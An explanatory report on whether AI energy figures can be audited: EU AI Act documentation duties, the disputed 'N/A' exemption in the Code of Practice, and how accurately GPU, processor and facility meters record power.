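# Auditable energy reporting for AI: what the rules require and whether the figures can be checked

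## Energy figures, meters and audits: the basic terms

Data centres, the buildings that house the servers behind websites, cloud software and AI, use about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or about 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency. The European Commission cites this estimate along with a projection of 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, and names computing for AI as the main cause of the growth. Lawmakers have responded by asking for figures on how much electricity a given piece of computing uses and the emissions that result. An energy figure is auditable when someone independent of the party that produced it can check it against evidence.

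Energy reporting rules apply to three units: the model, the facility and the company. A developer documents a model under the EU AI Act, an operator reports on a data centre under EU energy-efficiency law, and a large company reports on its operations as a whole in its sustainability report.

### Power, energy, training and inference

Power is the rate at which a device uses energy, measured in watts (W). Energy is power multiplied by time, so a 100 W television that runs for an hour uses 100 watt-hours (Wh). A kilowatt-hour (kWh), the unit on household electricity bills, is 1,000 Wh. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is 1,000 kWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million MWh. Some research papers use joules instead; one watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

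People often confuse power with energy. A "100-megawatt data centre" can draw up to 100 MW at any moment, but that figure doesn't show how much energy it uses over a year. At full load all year it would use 876,000 MWh, and at half load 438,000 MWh. Operators who report under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), the EU's reporting rules for data centres, therefore give both the installed power of their computing equipment in kW and the year's energy use in kWh.

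Small amounts of energy per use can add up to a large steady load. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, an open database of published estimates of AI energy use, equates 24 Wh per person per day across a billion people with an average draw of one gigawatt, about the output of a large power reactor. Ten prompts a day at 0.3 Wh each would use 3 Wh per person, or an average of 125 MW across a billion people.

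AI uses this electricity for training and inference. In training, a developer's chips process a huge body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. In inference, also called serving, the finished model takes in a request as tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces an answer token by token. A training run ends, so its energy use can in principle be given as one total in MWh. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, so its energy figure needs a denominator, called the functional unit, such as one prompt or 1,000 tokens.

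For a single request, Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, write the energy of the computing equipment as power times time:

E = P × (input tokens × seconds per input token + output tokens × seconds per output token) ÷ 3,600

Here P is the power, in watts, of the hardware counted toward the request, and dividing by 3,600 converts joules to watt-hours. If that hardware draws 1,000 W and the request takes 0.9 seconds, the energy is 0.25 Wh before cooling is added.

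### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity enters a data centre at the grid connection, passes through switchgear and transformers, and then splits. One branch powers the cooling, lights and security systems. The other goes to an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery-backed unit that keeps the servers running during a power cut, and then through distribution units to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Inside each server, a power supply feeds the processors, memory and AI chips. Some energy turns to heat at every stage, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Data Center Metering and Resource Guide* (2017) counts those losses in the facility's total. Operators can install a meter or sensor at each of these points.

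| Point | Instrument | What the reading covers |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility meter | The whole site's grid electricity: computing, cooling, losses |
| UPS output | Front panel or meter on the UPS | All computing equipment, plus losses between the UPS and the servers |
| Distribution unit output | Meter on the unit | Computing equipment, plus the smaller losses further down |
| Rack | Metered power strip | The equipment in that rack |
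| Server | Sensor at the power supply | One machine, with its AI chips, processors and memory |
| Chip | Sensor on the chip, which software reads | The AI chip alone |

Instruments further down this chain give more detail but cover less of the equipment. The utility meter measures all the electricity from the grid but does not show how much goes to each model, or to AI rather than e-mail. A chip sensor can track a single job, but it does not measure the electricity used by the host server's memory, idle spare machines or the cooling plant. No instrument measures the energy of a model directly, so somebody has to combine readings and decide how to divide the energy used by shared equipment among models. The sensors also introduce errors, which a later section covers.

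*Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2026), the ISO/IEC international standard, defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as a data centre's total energy use over twelve continuous months divided by the energy its IT equipment uses over the same months. Suppose a site takes 12,000 MWh from the grid in a year and the meters at its UPS outputs record 10,000 MWh. Its PUE is 12,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1.20, so cooling and losses add 0.2 kWh to every kWh of computing energy. At that PUE, the request that used 0.25 Wh at the server accounts for 0.30 Wh at the grid connection.

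PUE depends on where the operator measures IT energy. If the same site measured at the servers and found 9,600 MWh, because 400 MWh had been lost in distribution after the UPS, its PUE would be 1.25. The standard therefore defines three categories of PUE, according to whether IT energy is measured at the UPS, the distribution units or the equipment, and operators must report the category with the value. The EU regulation specifies the UPS reading, the coarsest of the three. The standard also forbids using PUE to compare different data centres, because weather, spare capacity and workload all affect it. This restriction is relevant to the EU's PUE classes, discussed later. PUE also doesn't measure whether the servers do useful work, so a hall of idle machines can have a very good PUE.

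The standard also requires energy meters to meet accuracy class 2 or better, where the class number is roughly the permitted error in per cent. An existing site without energy meters may automatically log power at least every five minutes and calculate energy from those readings, but it must then label its PUE as the lowest category.

### What an audit of a number needs

Accountants have the most developed rules for checking other people's figures, and they have extended these rules to environmental figures. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) has written a standard for checking sustainability information, ISSA 5000, which takes effect on 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025) explains that an audit, strictly speaking, is the kind of assurance that accountants give on financial statements.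 This report uses "audit" in its everyday sense of an independent check of a figure against evidence. For an energy figure, the requirements in IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) amount to five conditions.

1. A stated claim. The figure has to identify what it describes: which model or site, over which period, in which unit.
2. Criteria. These are the rules for producing the figure, and the people who rely on it must be able to read them. They may come from a law or a recognised standard, or the company may write its own, provided they are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.
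3. Retained evidence. Readings, logs and calculations must still exist when the checker arrives. EU data centre operators have to keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, which preserves where and with what they measured, though not necessarily the readings.
4. Access for an independent party. The checker cannot have prepared the figure, and needs a way into the records and, where necessary, the building.
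5. An error small enough not to matter.

Under the IAASB's guidance, an uncertain figure can still pass if the company can measure the quantity consistently against the criteria and a checker can test the result. If these conditions are not met and the company cannot fix the problem, the checker must decline the work. If a law requires the check anyway, the checker must not state in the report that the work followed ISSA 5000.

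An error, including an omission, is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions of the people who use the figure. The materiality threshold therefore depends on the user. An error of 10% could change the decision of a buyer choosing between two models at 0.30 and 0.33 Wh per prompt, but it would hardly matter to a grid planner who wants to know whether a service will need 100 MW or 1 GW.

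A check can provide limited or reasonable assurance. Limited assurance ends in a negative statement that, based on the work done, nothing came to the checker's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, the level of a financial audit, ends in a positive opinion that the figure is fairly stated in all material respects. Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because checkers test selectively and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance ranges from just above a trivial gain in confidence to just below reasonable assurance, so two limited-assurance statements may rest on very different amounts of work. Both levels require equally good criteria, so a developer with a vague definition of "prompt" cannot avoid the problem by choosing limited assurance.

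### Testing one claim: "our model uses 0.3 Wh per prompt"

If a developer makes this announcement and adds nothing, that is disclosure, because the public now has a number it did not have before. The claim is invented, but it resembles a real one. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the figure came with no measurement boundary or method. The developer in the invented example likewise has not said which version of the model it means, whether the figure includes cooling, or whether 0.3 Wh is a mean or a median.

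The last of these can cause large errors in a budget. Garland and Heneghan modelled the AI use of Australian universities and found that the most energy-hungry tenth of requests used about 60% of the electricity, so the mean is well above the figure for a typical request. One visible prompt can also trigger several hidden calls to the model. In their model, an institution that multiplied a "typical" figure by its number of prompts would understate its electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 at present and about 15 in a heavy-use scenario for 2030. For a university that sends a million prompts a year, the 0.3 Wh claim implies 300 kWh, while applying the present-day factor gives roughly 1,000 kWh. The factors depend on an assumed mix of tasks, so the direction of the error is more reliable than its size.

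Methodological transparency requires the developer to also explain how it got the number. Google did this for its Gemini assistant. Elsworth and colleagues listed every model behind the app, matched the models to machines and measured power at the machines' power supplies. They multiplied those readings by time and by PUE, then divided by the number of prompts over the same period. Excluding training, the median text prompt in May 2025 came to 0.24 Wh: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for host processors and memory, and 0.02 each for idle machines and building overhead.

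A published method lets a careful reader see details that the number alone doesn't show. For its "median prompt" figure, Google ranks its models by average energy per prompt, finds the model that serves the middle prompt in that ranking, and reports that model's average. The median over individual prompts could well be different. For the invented claim, the missing description might read "median text prompt, first quarter of 2026, power read at the server and multiplied by a PUE of 1.2, idle machines included, training excluded". *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a framework for company accounts, lists similar useful fields and ranks energy per 1,000 tokens as essential, the reference period as important and the version of the method as optional.

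The invented model's 0.3 Wh is a quarter higher than Google's 0.24 Wh, but three times a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh that Google also calculated, which counts only the AI chips and only the most efficient data centres. Figures are comparable only if they count the same equipment and divide by the same unit, and so far they mostly do not. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that public per-query figures differ by more than a factor of ten. Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold gap between two measurement approaches for the same open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

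Much of this depends on what each estimate counts. Bahi labelled 134 published estimates by which of five components they include (AI chips, host server, idle capacity, facility overhead and hardware manufacture), then rescaled them to a common boundary. On that basis, a short chat answer uses an estimated 0.34 Wh, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99, and five independent estimates for ordinary production chat systems agree within a factor of 1.8. This agreement is encouraging, but only 22 of the 134 estimates are direct measurements, while 98 are calculations, which can agree because they share assumptions. A common EU method would have to come from technical standards that the European Commission has requested. In *Energy and resource efficiency*, the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, describes these standards as not yet delivered, so the detailed requirements remain undefined.

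An energy figure is auditable only if an independent party can redo the calculation. To check the 0.3 Wh claim, that party would need the list of machines that served the model, their power logs, the meter readings behind the PUE, the prompt counts, and the rule for dividing up the energy of machines that also served other models. If the developer has deleted the logs or won't share them, outsiders can't test the figure, however well it is described, and can only make their own estimate. *Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, does this without access to providers' data centres. It multiplies the hardware's rated power by utilisation (assumed to be 70% where the vendor gives no value) and by PUE, then divides by the tokens produced per second. Such an estimate might expose a claim that is wrong by a factor of ten, but it could hardly distinguish 0.3 Wh from 0.4 Wh.

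Whether energy figures can be compared is a separate question from whether they can be audited. If ten developers used the same method but all refused inspection, their figures would be comparable but not auditable. A single developer could write sound criteria of its own and pass an audit against them, yet report a figure that can't be compared with anyone else's. An audit also doesn't require the developer to publish its logs, which matters because AI developers guard their model designs and server set-ups as commercial secrets. The auditor can read the logs in confidence, while the public sees the criteria and the conclusion.

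Someone still has to check the energy figures. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that rules on disclosing training data should come with the systems and authorities needed to verify the disclosures, and that government agencies have few AI experts to staff them. Electricity use is easier to verify in one respect, because the utility that sells power to a data centre also meters it. This gives the whole building a second record outside the operator's control, but there is no such record for a single model.

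## The EU AI Act's duty to document "known or estimated" energy

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) to document how much energy their models use. Under Article 53(1)(a), they must draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (Section 1, point 2(e)). The annex also allows a provider that doesn't know the figure to base it on information about the computing resources it used. The Bundesnetzagentur explains both the duty and this alternative to German companies.

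The Act gives no unit, period, system boundary or permitted error for this figure. Irina Orssich, a senior AI policy official at the Commission, explained that energy had come up in the negotiations with Parliament and the national governments, but "it was hardly possible to measure it", and the negotiators could not find a measurable legal wording (Euronews, 2024). The legislators settled for requiring a documented figure and gave the Commission a power, so far unused, to set the method later.

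"Known or estimated" covers both figures measured with meters and figures calculated from other quantities. A provider that kept meter readings for its training run knows the energy. On a plain reading, it can't replace those readings with a rougher calculation from computing resources, because the Act allows that calculation only where the energy is unknown. But Annex XI doesn't require a provider to install meters or ask its cloud company for readings, so it can leave the energy unknown and calculate it instead. It should always have a starting point for the calculation, because point 2(d) already requires it to document the computing resources and time used for training.

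Providers must give the documentation, on request, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities. Article 78 requires these authorities to keep it confidential. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, but not their energy figures. Companies that build products on a model receive separate documentation under Annex XII, which has no energy item. A bank that wants the training energy of a model it licenses, for example for its own emissions accounts, has no right to the figure under Article 53 and has to ask the provider.

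### Providers, dates and fines

The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider can be based in any country, but one outside the EU must appoint a representative within the EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. The Commission treats training compute above 10^23 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers) as an indication that a model is general-purpose.

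A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, and the company then documents only the modification. A model that a developer trains only for internal use generally falls outside the duty, however much electricity the training took, because the developer never places it on the market.

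Open-source providers are mostly exempt. A provider doesn't have to produce technical documentation, including an energy figure, if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its architecture and information on its use. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The exemption spares small developers some paperwork, but the lost information is hard to replace. Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open model and measure the energy it uses to answer prompts, but hardly anyone can afford to repeat the training to measure how much energy it took.

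Training energy also plays a small part in deciding which models have systemic risk. Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria for designating them, lists estimated training energy as one possible indicator of training compute, alongside cost and time. The Green Software Foundation, a non-profit that promotes lower-emission software, points out that energy isn't a criterion in its own right.

The duty took effect in stages:

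| Date | What changed, or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers of newly released models must have the documentation |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have the documentation for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

For the first year, providers had a duty that the Commission could not yet punish them for breaching, and a model from June 2025 can still lawfully lack an energy figure. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with the European Parliament and Council's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" in *The National Law Review* (July 2026). That delay does not apply to general-purpose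 models, which are a separate category.

Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €20 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, so a careless energy figure in such a reply carries some legal risk of its own.

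The procedure for these fines is not yet settled. artificialintelligenceact.eu has a German text of implementing rules with procedural safeguards for providers that face one. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart a five-year limitation period, up to a cap of ten years. If rules like these come to cover energy documentation, a provider might have to defend a training figure many years after the run, and its defence would depend heavily on whether anyone had kept the power logs.

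### The energy entries in the Model Documentation Form

Annex XI lists topics but does not specify what counts as a sufficient answer. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, adds that detail through the Model Documentation Form in its Transparency chapter. Independent experts drafted the Code with input from industry, civil society and academia. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with Article 53, while other providers must demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so neither committed to the form's energy entries.

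There are four such entries. The answers in the right-hand column are invented.

| Entry | What the provider fills in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used for training | A measured or estimated amount in MWh, to at least two significant figures; or "N/A" if it can't make an estimate because it lacks critical information from a compute or hardware provider | 17,000 MWh |
| Method for training energy | A description, in about 100 words | Meters at the servers, multiplied by a PUE of 1.2 |
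| Computation used for inference | A benchmarked number of floating point operations, to at least two significant figures | 5.0 × 10^17 |
| Method for inference computation | The task and the hardware behind that number | Generating 100,000 tokens on 64 chips of a named type |

Reporting energy to two significant figures limits only the rounding error. An entry of 17,000 MWh stands for anything between 16,500 and 17,500 MWh, or about 3% either way. The true uncertainty may be far larger, especially if the provider estimated the figure, and the form doesn't ask for a range. A reading from calibrated meters and an estimate based on the chips' rated power would look the same in the MWh entry, so the AI Office has to use the description of the method to tell them apart.

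A hundred words can identify a method, but hardly in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. Suppose a provider's server meters recorded 14,400 MWh during training, at a site with a PUE of 1.2. The provider could enter 14,000 MWh for the servers alone, or 17,000 MWh for the servers with cooling and losses (14,400 × 1.2 = 17,280). Both would be correct, because the form doesn't define what the figure must include. A careful description would give the instrument, the PUE and the dates, so the AI Office could at least tell which figure it had, but there would be no room for a list of machines or a log of failed runs. Signatories promise to keep each version of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, but that covers the description and the figure, not necessarily the readings behind them.

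For inference, the form records the number of arithmetic operations in a benchmark instead of energy, although the Green Software Foundation's summary of the Code lists energy consumption during inference among the required items, "where applicable". According to a note to the form, the "energy consumption of the model" in the Act includes inference as well as training, but inference energy depends on factors beyond the model itself. The entry is therefore limited to computation, which depends only on the model.

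This argument has considerable merit, because the same model can use very different amounts of energy on different systems. The 5.0 × 10^17 operations in the example, enough to generate 100,000 tokens, would use about 139 Wh on a system that performs 10^12 useful operations per joule, and about 694 Wh on one that performs a fifth as many. Whoever runs the model chooses the chips and decides how many requests to process at once. With an open model, that may be thousands of companies the provider has never heard of and can't meter. A single energy figure for the model would therefore describe only one of many possible set-ups.

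The same argument applies to training, whose energy use also depends on chips, buildings and cooling that are not part of the model, yet the form requires a training figure in MWh. Providers can usually find out how much energy training used because they arrange the run, whereas they may not control the machines used for inference. But many providers also serve their own models. Google controls the machines behind Gemini and, as Elsworth and colleagues described, has already calculated an energy figure per prompt. The form could have required inference energy for services that providers run themselves, and operations for everything else, which would have been consistent with the reason given in the note. With the current form, the AI Office can compare how many operations two models need for a task, provided the tasks match, but it gets no information about the electricity used to serve them.

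The form designates the energy entries for the AI Office and the national authorities, which receive them only on request. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of their documentation but does not require publication.

### When a provider enters "N/A"

Many developers rent their chips from a cloud company. They know what they rented and for how long, but the cloud company may not tell them how much power the servers drew or how efficient the data center is. The "N/A" option is for developers in this position. How many qualify depends on how strictly one reads its wording.

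Read strictly, the condition is met only if the provider cannot make an estimate, which would be true of almost no provider. In a separate part of the form, on training compute, the provider gives the AI Office the number of operations and the training time, including "hardware days" for each type of chip. Those entries provide most of the information needed for a rough energy estimate. If a provider reports 400,000 days on a chip rated at 400 W, the chips alone can have used at most about 3,840 MWh. That figure leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling, and the chips probably ran below their rated power, but it is an estimate, and publicly available values could fill some of the gaps.

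The form doesn't define "critical information". Read loosely, the condition covers any provider that lacks information it would need for a good estimate, which would include nearly everyone who rents computing capacity. The form's demand for two significant figures encourages this reading, since an honest provider may feel that it can't defend "17,000 MWh" when it knows only that the answer lies between 10,000 and 30,000. Allowing a range would have removed much of this difficulty. The fines also encourage the loose reading, because a badly wrong number looks more like misleading information than a blank with an explanation.

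If a provider enters "N/A" for energy, neither the Code nor the form commits the AI Office to supplying a figure, though the Office could try to estimate one from the compute entries. If it did so regularly, providers would have less reason to enter "N/A", since they might end up with a figure they disliked and had no part in producing.

Such an estimate would still differ from documentation by the provider, because the provider would not have endorsed the number or be accountable for its accuracy. The AI Office would have to assume the quantities that the provider said it was missing, such as the servers' actual power draw, unless the Office could get them from the cloud company or elsewhere. The result might well be accurate enough to distinguish a 2,000 MWh training run from a 20,000 MWh one, but it couldn't support a close comparison with a competitor's metered run. It would also give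 the provider's cloud company no reason to start sharing readings.

The AI Office might be able to estimate training energy from the provider's compute figures, and that possibility alone weakens the case for the exemption. If the Office could make such an estimate, so could the provider, which knows its own training run at least as well.

### The dispute over the exemption

Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the AI Act through the legislative process, criticised the exemption within weeks of the Code's publication. He demanded that the Commission fix it in its forthcoming assessment of whether the Code was adequate (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker slams AI Act’s code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*). On 1 August 2025 the Commission judged the Code adequate with the exemption still in it. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who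 investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025), he argued that the exemption violates the binding text of the law and makes the transparency duties unenforceable.

The claim that the exemption violates the law starts from the wording of Annex XI, under which the documentation "shall contain at least" the listed items, including energy. If the energy is unknown, the provider may estimate it from the computing resources used. These two provisions seem to cover every case, since the provider either knows the energy or estimates it. Allowing "N/A" as an answer lets the provider do neither, and a voluntary code can't remove a requirement set by a regulation.

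A defender of the Code has two replies in the text of the Annex. First, its list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the contents were not meant to be the same for every provider. But the exemption doesn't depend on size or risk. A provider of one of the world's largest models could use it if its cloud company didn't provide the information. Second, a provider whose energy use is unknown "may" base the figure on computing resources, which sounds optional. But "may" is more naturally read as permission to use a particular method. If it allowed providers to give no figure, any provider could escape the duty by not measuring, and the words "or estimated" would have no purpose. On the wording, Lagodinsky's position seems stronger, at least for a provider that could have made a rough estimate and didn't.

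It is less clear whether the exemption makes the duty unenforceable. Under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore, in principle, tell a signatory that its "N/A" was proper under the Code but still breached Annex XI. This would be awkward in practice, because the Commission's guidelines say it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and a company that had followed it fully would have a strong argument against a finding of negligence. The exemption probably leaves the legal duty unchanged but removes most of the risk of enforcement for signatories. Providers that have not signed can't rely on the exemption, so they may face a stricter duty than signatories.

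The Commission told Lagodinsky that its role is limited to deciding whether the Code as a whole is adequate and does not include amending the Code to match the Act, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. There is a practical case for this limit. Experts outside the Commission drafted the text, and companies decided whether to sign it as it stood. If the Commission could rewrite entries during its assessment, signatories would be committed to something they hadn't agreed to. Rejecting the whole Code over one energy entry would also have discarded its chapters on copyright and safety.

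But Article 56 of the Act, as passed in 2024, provides for an assessment of whether a code covers the obligations in Article 53. Even if the verdict is on the Code as a whole, it's hard to see how anyone could reach it without comparing the Code with the individual obligations, including the duty to document energy. The Commission could have answered Lagodinsky's complaint by finding either that there was no gap or that the gap was too small to justify rejecting the Code. The Commission didn't remove the exemption because it lacked the power to edit the Code, but that doesn't settle whether the exemption is compatible with the Act.

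Lagodinsky had also suggested that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, a binding measure that would give it "general validity" and make it apply uniformly across the EU. This would turn a voluntary promise into a general rule if the energy entry were corrected first, but approving the Code unchanged would give the exemption legal standing it now lacks.

The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the complaint. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* records that case 3162/2025/MIK opened on 19 February 2026, and the European Ombudsman's *What's new* (2026) dates the public announcement to 24 February. The case's official title concerns how the Commission "assessed energy consumption provisions of the Code of Practice", so the inquiry was into the Commission's conduct rather than that of any AI company. Anjinho asked the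 Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting, to clarify why it believed it had no power to assess individual elements of the Code, and to explain what reasoning it would apply when deciding whether to approve the Code by implementing act. She requested a first meeting by 20 March.

The European Ombudsman has closed her inquiry. Her announcement of 8 October, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026), encourages the Commission to achieve the Act's aims for energy data. The request is addressed only to the Commission and her decision is not binding, so it can't remove "N/A" from the form or make a provider replace it with a number. Changing the entry would require a revision of the Code, while a delegated act under Article 53(5) could set a common method for measuring and calculating energy use. The Commission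 has begun to study the question, and Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation meant to inform a measurement framework for the Act. Until one of these produces a rule, a signatory that rents its chips can still leave its training energy blank if it is prepared to argue that the missing information was critical.

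## Measured energy: what the instruments record and how far they err

A meter or sensor reading is the natural basis for "known" energy under the AI Act, but electronic readings are partly calculated. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing, doesn't sense energy directly. Current flows through a small resistor, a circuit measures the voltage across it, and the card calculates the current and then the power. Software averages the power and adds it up over time. An error at any step affects the final figure in kilowatt-hours.

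Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took several NVIDIA cards apart and found current-sensing resistors on most of the newer ones. Some older and cheaper cards have none and infer power from how busy the chip's circuits are, so their readings are estimates.

| Instrument | What it covers | What it leaves out | Update interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU sensor | One GPU card | Host processors, host memory, fans, power-supply losses | 1 to 100 milliseconds (ms) | About ±5% in tests of NVIDIA cards |
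| Processor counters | Processor and its memory | GPUs, disks, fans, power-supply losses | About 1 ms | No single agreed figure |
| Server management controller | The whole server | Distribution losses, cooling plant | 0.1 seconds to 5 minutes | Within 1% or 5% on two supercomputer designs |
| Rack power distribution unit | Everything plugged into it | Losses further up, cooling plant | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
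| Facility energy meter | The site, or one branch of its supply | Any split by job or model | Continuous running total | About ±2% for class 2 |

### What a GPU sensor records

Users of NVIDIA cards read the sensor through nvidia-smi, a command-line program, or through NVML, the software library beneath it. Both give power in watts. Many cards also keep a running total of energy, so users can calculate the energy used over a period by subtracting the reading at the start from the reading at the end.

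Yang and colleagues tested the power readings on more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations. Their program switched each card between heavy load and idle at controlled intervals, so they knew what the readings should be. On the about 20 cards they had physical access to, they could also use an external meter, which sat between the power supply and the card and took 5,000 readings a second. On the A100 and H100, two of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, nvidia-smi gave a new value every 100 ms, but that value averaged only 25 ms of activity and omitted the other 75 ms. When they ran the same 325 ms program four times on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 W to 200 W.

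NVIDIA documented its power readings as accurate to within 5 W, but Yang and colleagues found that the error grew with the load. It stayed within about 5% for most cards, which is up to 35 W on a chip that draws 700 W. Across nine ordinary computing tasks, uncorrected readings from a single run differed from the external meter by 39.27% on average. The error fell to 4.89% when they ran each task 32 times or for at least five seconds, varied the timing between runs, discarded the start-up readings and realigned the rest. The remaining error matched each card's own fixed error.

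The external meter's current reading is accurate to ±0.5 A, which is 4% of the 12.5 A that a card draws at 150 W, and the meter didn't capture a minor supply line that can carry up to 10 W. Both limitations matter less at high loads, but part of the 5% may come from the meter rather than the cards.

Several recent studies use the energy counter's running total instead. Patrou, Prokopenko and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels*, chose it for two H100s because power samples can miss short bursts. They timed 100 updates of the counter, found a median interval of 100 ms, and decided not to measure anything shorter than 101 ms directly. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre cards have the counter but the workstation and consumer cards that most academic groups own do not.

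The counter's accuracy is harder to establish than its timing. *MelT* (2026), a paper on audio processing, compared the counter's readings with sampled power and found that the two agreed within 1.0%. But both values came from the same card, so a resistor that is 5% off would presumably shift both.

In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) checked nvidia-smi against a calibrated laboratory meter, accurate to 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of its range. They connected the meter to a server with four H100s, trained 500 image-recognition models on one of the GPUs, and compared the energy recorded for each epoch (one pass through the training data). Per epoch, nvidia-smi correlated poorly with the meter, at 0.64, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. In 39% of the epochs, it logged ten readings or fewer over an average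 of 11.8 seconds, instead of the more than one hundred expected at ten a second. Readings taken directly through NVML correlated with the meter at 0.99, so the fault lay in the use of nvidia-smi rather than in the sensor.

For complete training runs, nvidia-smi also reached 0.99, but readings can rise and fall with the meter and still be too low. The median shortfall was 8.3 Wh, about 12% of the median 67 Wh per run. This shortfall is uncertain because the meter measured the whole server. To isolate the GPU, Kocher and colleagues subtracted the processor and memory readings and a further 811 W for everything else. That remainder was 783 W when the server was idle and 941 W in a stress test. If it was 30 W higher during training than they assumed, much of the shortfall would disappear.

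AMD's sensors are faster, with on-chip energy counters that update every millisecond. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the sensors on up to 512 GPUs of the Frontier supercomputer and 480 newer processors, which combine a CPU and GPU, on an HPE cluster called Portage. On Frontier, power calculated from the counters was about 9% below the readings of sensors on the server's main board. Both could be accurate, because the board sensors measure power before a voltage conversion that loses 5–10% of it. Anyone reporting an energy figure therefore has to state where it was measured as well as with which instrument.

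van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *PowerSensor3*, built an external sensor that takes 20,000 readings a second and tried it on one card from each maker. The AMD card's own readings matched it closely. On the NVIDIA card, NVML's instantaneous reading followed the general level but missed brief dips in power, while its older averaged reading was useless for a task of about two seconds.

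### From the processor to the facility meter

Intel processors have energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026) lists separate counters for the whole processor package, its cores, its built-in graphics and the attached memory, all updated roughly every millisecond. *Dissecting the software-based measurement of CPU energy consumption* (2024) cites earlier validation studies and treats RAPL as reliable enough to need no further testing. Kocher and colleagues attribute RAPL's good reputation on servers to Intel's switch from modelling power to measuring it.

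The counters cover much less of an AI server than of an ordinary one. According to *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025), processors and memory account for about 63% of a typical server's energy, and up to 79% at high load. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a server with two of NVIDIA's recent Blackwell GPUs while an AI agent fixed software bugs. It drew 1,406 W on average:

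| Part of the server | Power | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPUs | 785 W | 55.9% |
| Two processors | 333 W | 23.7% |
| Memory | 14 W | 1.0% |
| Fans, power supply, voltage conversion and the rest | 274 W | 19.5% |

An operator who logged only the GPUs would miss 44% of this server's energy. Across the three kinds of work that Luo and colleagues tested, the missing share was 41–45%. The share depends on the machine, so multiplying every GPU reading by one standard factor would not be accurate. In Google's figures for Gemini, the AI chips used 0.14 of the 0.20 Wh that went to active machines, so logging only the chips would miss 30%.

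Luo and colleagues read the server total once a second from the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main board that monitors temperature, fans and power. The controller's value for the processors agreed with RAPL to within 0.6%, which supports the processor figure, but they had no external meter to check the total.

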